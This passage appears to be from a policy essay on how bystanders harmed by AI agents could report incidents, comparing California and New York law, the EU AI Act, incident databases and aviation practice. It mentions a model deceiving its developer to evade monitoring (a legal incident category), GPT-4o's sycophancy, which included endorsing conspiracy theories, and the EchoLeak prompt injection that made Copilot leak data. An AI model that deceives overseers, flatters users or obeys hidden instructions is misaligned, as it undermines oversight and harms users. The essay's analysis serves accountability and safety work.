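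The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, to publish a way for a natural person to contact them whenever they release such a model. This helps non-users a little, because the wording includes people who have never used the product. But the developer doesn't have to reply, investigate or keep count of the messages, and a general enquiries address would probably satisfy the law. New York's RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), contains the same requirement.

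Neither law covers the software company behind the sales pitch, because it doesn't train models. The shop owner could write to the model's developer instead, but she doesn't know who that is.

### Public databases

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide what to publish. Wei and Heim found that most of the database's top contributors belonged to civil society. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that scans news headlines worldwide for AI incidents. An affected party, such as a shop owner, would need a journalist to cover the incident before it could appear there.

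A typical entry in the AI Incident Database describes the New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software. Dai and colleagues point out that such entries report news events involving any AI system, so adding them up gives little more than a rough count of stories by type and severity, and can't show how a particular system behaves.

The Agent Incident Registry, run by the AI security company Enkrypt AI, covers only agents. Enkrypt AI's *Submit an incident* (2026) asks for a source that staff can retrieve. Staff copy a sentence from the source that confirms what happened, classify the event and give it a permanent number. They quarantine anything they can't verify. The *Agent Incident Registry* also distinguishes between cases that harmed a real party and researchers' demonstrations that harm was possible.

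These rules protect well against invented incidents, and submitters can ask to stay anonymous in the published record. But the shop owner's only evidence is a message that nobody else can see. She could publish it on a blog and submit the link, but few people would do that over a sales pitch. The German wiki's moderator could cite a public edit history, but would have struggled to find a sentence confirming that AI agents wrote the posts.

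Enkrypt AI also merges duplicate submissions by hand. This suits a catalogue of incidents, but it hides how many people complained about each one unless the registry also shows that number.

### What California and New York will accept

SB 53 lets members of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The form is already online, and the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes submissions as confidential. Four kinds of event count:

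- Somebody gets at a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property, through certain causes such as a weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and somebody dies or is injured.
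- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without harming anyone, and outsiders can rarely observe it. The wiki's moderator could see thousands of strange posts but could not tell whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI. Yet the form requires people who report an incident to explain why it qualifies.

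California must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review those from the public. From January 2027 it must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, so a public report that nobody reviews won't be counted. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the consequences of reporting as unclear. SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers from retaliation, but it doesn't protect companies that evaluate models, or a shop owner whose account a developer closes after she complains.

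New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It defines critical safety incidents as California's law does, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) also makes reviewing reports from the public optional. Developers have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours can start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a well-documented complaint from a victim could trigger the deadline. That gives outsiders more influence than the optional review does, though only over catastrophes.

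### Article 73 in Europe

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national regulators. It became applicable on 2 August 2026, but it will probably have little practical effect for another year, because the chapter III rules that define high-risk systems and their suppliers' duties do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a package of amendments postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring. AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, indicates that other high-risk systems may have until 2028.

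Even then it won't cover the software company's agent, because writing sales emails isn't on the list. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Article 85 also lets anyone complain to a national regulator about a suspected breach of the AI Act, but a shop owner who gets an annoying message will seldom have reason to suspect one.

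The amendments also change who receives some reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office becomes the sole supervisor of systems whose supplier also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and will receive serious incident reports. This could cover ChatGPT Agent, but not an agent that a small firm builds on another company's model.

Lawyers and trainers have tried to determine whether the 2026 cases must be reported under the EU AI Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion but that future incidents may not have to be reported. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) puts the German wiki case below the Act's serious-incident threshold.

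| Harm | Reportable in California or New York? | A serious incident in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 unwanted sales emails | No | No |
| A false claim that a charity endorsed a product | No | Very unlikely |
| An order for shoes in the wrong size | No | No |
| A wiki filled with agents' posts | Not for the harm to the wiki | No, according to Hennis |
| The break-in at Hugging Face | Only if the model's deception of its developer met the fourth test | Yes, according to Herbosch |

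High thresholds can be justified for an emergency office, which could otherwise miss a catastrophe among many complaints about spam. But both state laws measure the damage from a single incident, so small harms from separate incidents are never reportable, however many people suffer them. Vague thresholds also cause problems. Wei and Heim cite research on American laws that required companies to report stolen data unless it was encrypted. Companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumers made 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches.

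Regulators can also ask questions without waiting for a report. The European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission could do so because the incidents were already public.

### The channels against the six conditions

Whether a victim can see the failure depends on the failure and not on the channel, so the table covers the other five conditions.

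| Channel | Attributable? | Who is likely to report? | Can it give a rate? | Must anyone act? | Privacy and misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's contact address | Only if the victim picks the right developer | Mostly users | Only the developer could work one out | No | The developer learns who complained |
| AI Incident Database | From public sources | People who follow AI news | No | No | Editors check submissions |
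| OECD monitor | From news stories | Journalists, indirectly | No | No | Uses published information |
| Agent Incident Registry | A source must confirm an agent's role | People with a published source | No | No | Strict checks; anonymity possible |
| California and New York forms | The reporter must explain why the event qualifies | Witnesses to a catastrophe | No | Only on developers' reports | Exempt from public records laws |
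| EU complaints | The complainant must suspect a breach | People who know the Act | No | The regulator should consider it | Depends on the national regulator |

The most consistent weakness of these channels is that they lack data on how often agents are used, so the reports can't be turned into failure rates. A single good report to a public channel can still reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought of.

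### The ChatGPT update that users complained about

Public complaints have changed an AI product at least once. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. People posted examples in which ChatGPT endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged someone to stop taking medication. OpenAI had withdrawn the update by 29 April.

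Dai and colleagues use the episode to argue for what they call aggregated individual reporting. People report specific experiences with a named AI system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. Non-users can report too, such as patients whose doctor uses an AI to take notes. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

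In 2025, likes and reposts on Twitter, though not designed for incident reporting, showed that many people had noticed the same problem with an OpenAI update. The examples were funny or alarming enough to spread. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions after weeks of talking to ChatGPT. Those accounts reached national magazines but prompted no comparable response from OpenAI. Dai and colleagues suggest that individual stories put less pressure on a company than a visible pattern does. They also accept a simpler explanation, which seems at least as important: OpenAI could reverse the faulty update within days but had no such remedy for delusions that developed over weeks.

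The ChatGPT episode is encouraging evidence that outsiders can catch what a developer's tests miss. It is weaker evidence that strangers bothered by an agent could do the same. Everyone who complained about ChatGPT knew which product they were using and could try the same prompt again. The 500 recipients of a sales email don't know about one another. The reports also didn't explain the fault, and Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI itself found the cause hard to identify, because several changes had each looked beneficial and may have done harm only in combination.

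Passing on complaints one at a time doesn't reveal patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in its complaint database, but Dai and colleagues found no sign that the database had led to wider enforcement or new laws. By contrast, the FairFare project pools ride-hailing drivers' pay records, and the resulting statistics helped drivers organise and influenced legislation.

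### Agents as witnesses

Chan and colleagues propose a reporting infrastructure with three parts: tools for collecting information and filing reports, filters that pick out the useful reports, and methods for analysing and responding to them at scale. Their most distinctive suggestion is that agents should file reports too. If a shop owner's AI assistant sorts her messages, it could recognise a sales pitch and report it without taking any of her time. This would largely solve the problem of harms going unreported because they are too small to be worth a complaint.

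Having assistants file reports for their users would also create new problems. An assistant might report messages that its user would have liked, and a change in its software could double the number of reports overnight. Dishonest people could use agents to write thousands of convincing false complaints, a danger Chan and colleagues acknowledge. A collector should therefore count reports from people and from agents separately, and check a sample of the agents' reports with the people they act for.

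Chan and colleagues leave open who should respond to a report about an agent that runs on its owner's computer, where no cloud company can switch it off.

### Lessons from aviation and railways

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries and identified seven choices that a designer has to make: the system's goal, who reports to whom, which types of incident it covers, whether it includes near misses, whether reporting is compulsory, how far it protects reporters' identities, and what happens after a report. The goal affects most of the other choices. Few systems manage both learning and punishment, because learning requires people to admit mistakes and the threat of punishment discourages them from doing so.

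The best-known learning system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it because it doesn't regulate airlines. Staff remove identifying details, and the aviation regulator mostly can't use the reports to punish anyone. When the railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical data.

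The comparison fits developers better than it fits receiving parties. A pilot who reports an error may be confessing to it, so immunity is a strong incentive. A shop owner, who has nothing to confess, needs a quick form, some protection from retaliation and a reason to think somebody will read her report.

Other findings from hospitals and aviation apply more easily to agents. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents had caused no harm, so a system that accepted only harmful events would have missed most of them. For agents, near misses would include the emails to invented addresses in the AI Village and the failed hack on a US government website. Collecting reports from several groups also helps. A study of aircraft collisions with wildlife estimated that 91% reached the regulator's database. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed, and air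 traffic staff supplied 7% of the total.

### What an investigator needs

A deployer can learn from a complaint that something went wrong, but seldom why. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how people built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are failures within the task, such as overlooking a line in a document, though Ezell and colleagues stress that the term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

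To tell these apart, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system (and sometimes access to the system itself), and details of the tools the agent used. The recipient of an agent's email has none of these. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what an incident report should contain from what the company should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The report would include the exact model and system version, a description of the tools and a redacted log. The company would keep the full log, a record of recent changes to the system and the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping basket.

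EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker make the assistant disclose confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices don't show whether Copilot failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or recognised them and complied anyway. The two failures might need different fixes.

Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage at all. A collector should therefore ask the deployer to preserve its logs at the first sign of a pattern, even though it's still too early to blame anyone.

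### An illustrative agent report

Suppose the software company's agent follows up its 500 emails by filling in the contact form on each stranger's website. Of the 500 sites, 300 run on the same shop platform. The platform adds an "unwanted" button beside each message, and 24 owners press it. At the end of the week, the platform sends a collector the report below. The format and values are invented.

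| Field | Value | Where the field comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Type of problem | Unwanted contact | Complaint reports, with more categories |
| Software and format version | ShopForms 3.1, version 1 | Complaint reports |
| Reporting organisation and contact | The shop platform | DMARC |
| Period | 2–8 November 2026 | DMARC |
| Network address | 203.0.113.77 | Both |
| Claimed deployer | softwareco.example | DMARC, which uses the "From" domain |
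| Identity check | No signature; the message names the company | DMARC, adapted |
| What the platform did | Delivered the messages | DMARC |
| Number of actions | 300 | DMARC |
| Kind of action | Contact form submitted | New |
| Complaints | 24 | New as a total |
| Complaints from people who had asked it to stop | 9 | New |
| Reason to suspect an agent | 300 differently worded messages in 25 minutes | New |
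| Evidence available | Five owners will share their messages | New |

The report omits the full message, which a normal email complaint contains, because each pitch mentions something about the shop and would identify its owner. It also omits the model because the platform can't know it.

The totals for actions and complaints matter most, because neither DMARC nor an email complaint supplies both. From these totals, the collector can calculate that owners objected to 8% of the messages. If owners object to 2% of sales pitches on average, this agent's rate is four times the average. The comparison is reasonably fair because nearly every sales pitch names its seller, so the company's rate isn't higher just because it identifies itself.

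### From the shop to the software company

1. A shop owner presses the button. She doesn't have to know what an agent is or fill in anything else.
2. The platform counts the complaints and the messages, removes the owners' names and sends the report.
3. The collector checks that the report came from the platform and looks for matches. A second platform has 11 complaints about the same company.
4. Nobody has yet shown that the company sent the messages, because a rival could have used its name. The collector therefore records the company as "claimed" and publishes nothing.
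5. The collector finds the address that the company has published for such reports, which its agent can't read. It sends the totals and asks the company to keep its logs for early November.
6. An employee searches the logs and finds 300 successful form submissions in the right 25 minutes. The agent had saved people's requests to stop in its email tool, but its form-filling tool never checked that list. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, this is a contextual factor.
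7. The company connects the list to both tools. It tells the collector the cause, the model version and the software around the model.
8. The collector adds the answer to its records. If 30 other deployers using the same software report the same cause, it can alert the software's maker.

The last two steps provide information that no victim could. They are also the most likely to fail, because the company gains little by answering. If it doesn't answer, the collector could turn to the platform, which can block the company's messages. If the pitch hadn't named a seller, the process would have stopped at step 4.

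A serious case such as the Hugging Face intrusion should skip most of this, so the collector would also need an emergency contact at each large developer.

### Who should collect the reports?

Developers have the strongest technical case for running a reporting channel. Dai and colleagues note that a company collecting reports about its own system has the fullest information and can change the system directly, as OpenAI did in April 2025. But it may define the problem too narrowly or ignore the results. Ezell and colleagues add that developers have poor incentives to share what they find. A developer also sees only complaints about its own models.

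Platforms are better placed to receive complaints. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which 81% of consumers with a faulty product had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a public authority. Platforms can also count actions and block offenders. However, some platforms sell their own agents, which gives them a conflict of interest. Amazon, for example, is unlikely to be neutral about complaints against a rival's shopping assistant. Platforms also can't see what the same agent does elsewhere.

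An industry body could pool reports from many platforms, as the phishing and fraud hubs do. It could promise confidentiality and avoid the suspicion that a regulator would face. The failure of the railway scheme is the main reason to doubt that this would work, because a voluntary body has little to offer if the largest developers stay out. If they join and fund it, they may influence what it publishes.

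A public agency can compel companies to answer, and some evidence suggests that compulsion works. Wei and Heim cite a study finding that laws requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%. But a regulator may not want to invite reports that make its own record look bad. A government can also open a form to the public without promising to read the reports, as California and New York have done.

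These arguments conflict less if different organisations divide the work. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center gives the public one place to report oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then passes each report to the responsible agency. For agents, platforms could provide the report button and count the reports, and a neutral body with no power to punish could combine the counts and contact deployers. A regulator would intervene only when a deployer repeatedly failed to answer or the harm was serious. In those cases, victims' reports could go to the regulator, while a deployer's candid account of its own mistakes stayed with the neutral body, much as pilots' reports stay with NASA.

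The hardest problem is getting deployers to answer a body that can't punish them. Experiments on security notices suggest that many wouldn't, and that small firms would be the least likely to. Platforms could fix much of this by requiring a working reporting address for access, as large mailbox providers did with authentication. But unless several platforms act together, each has a reason to wait, because the first to turn agents away may lose their business to a competitor.
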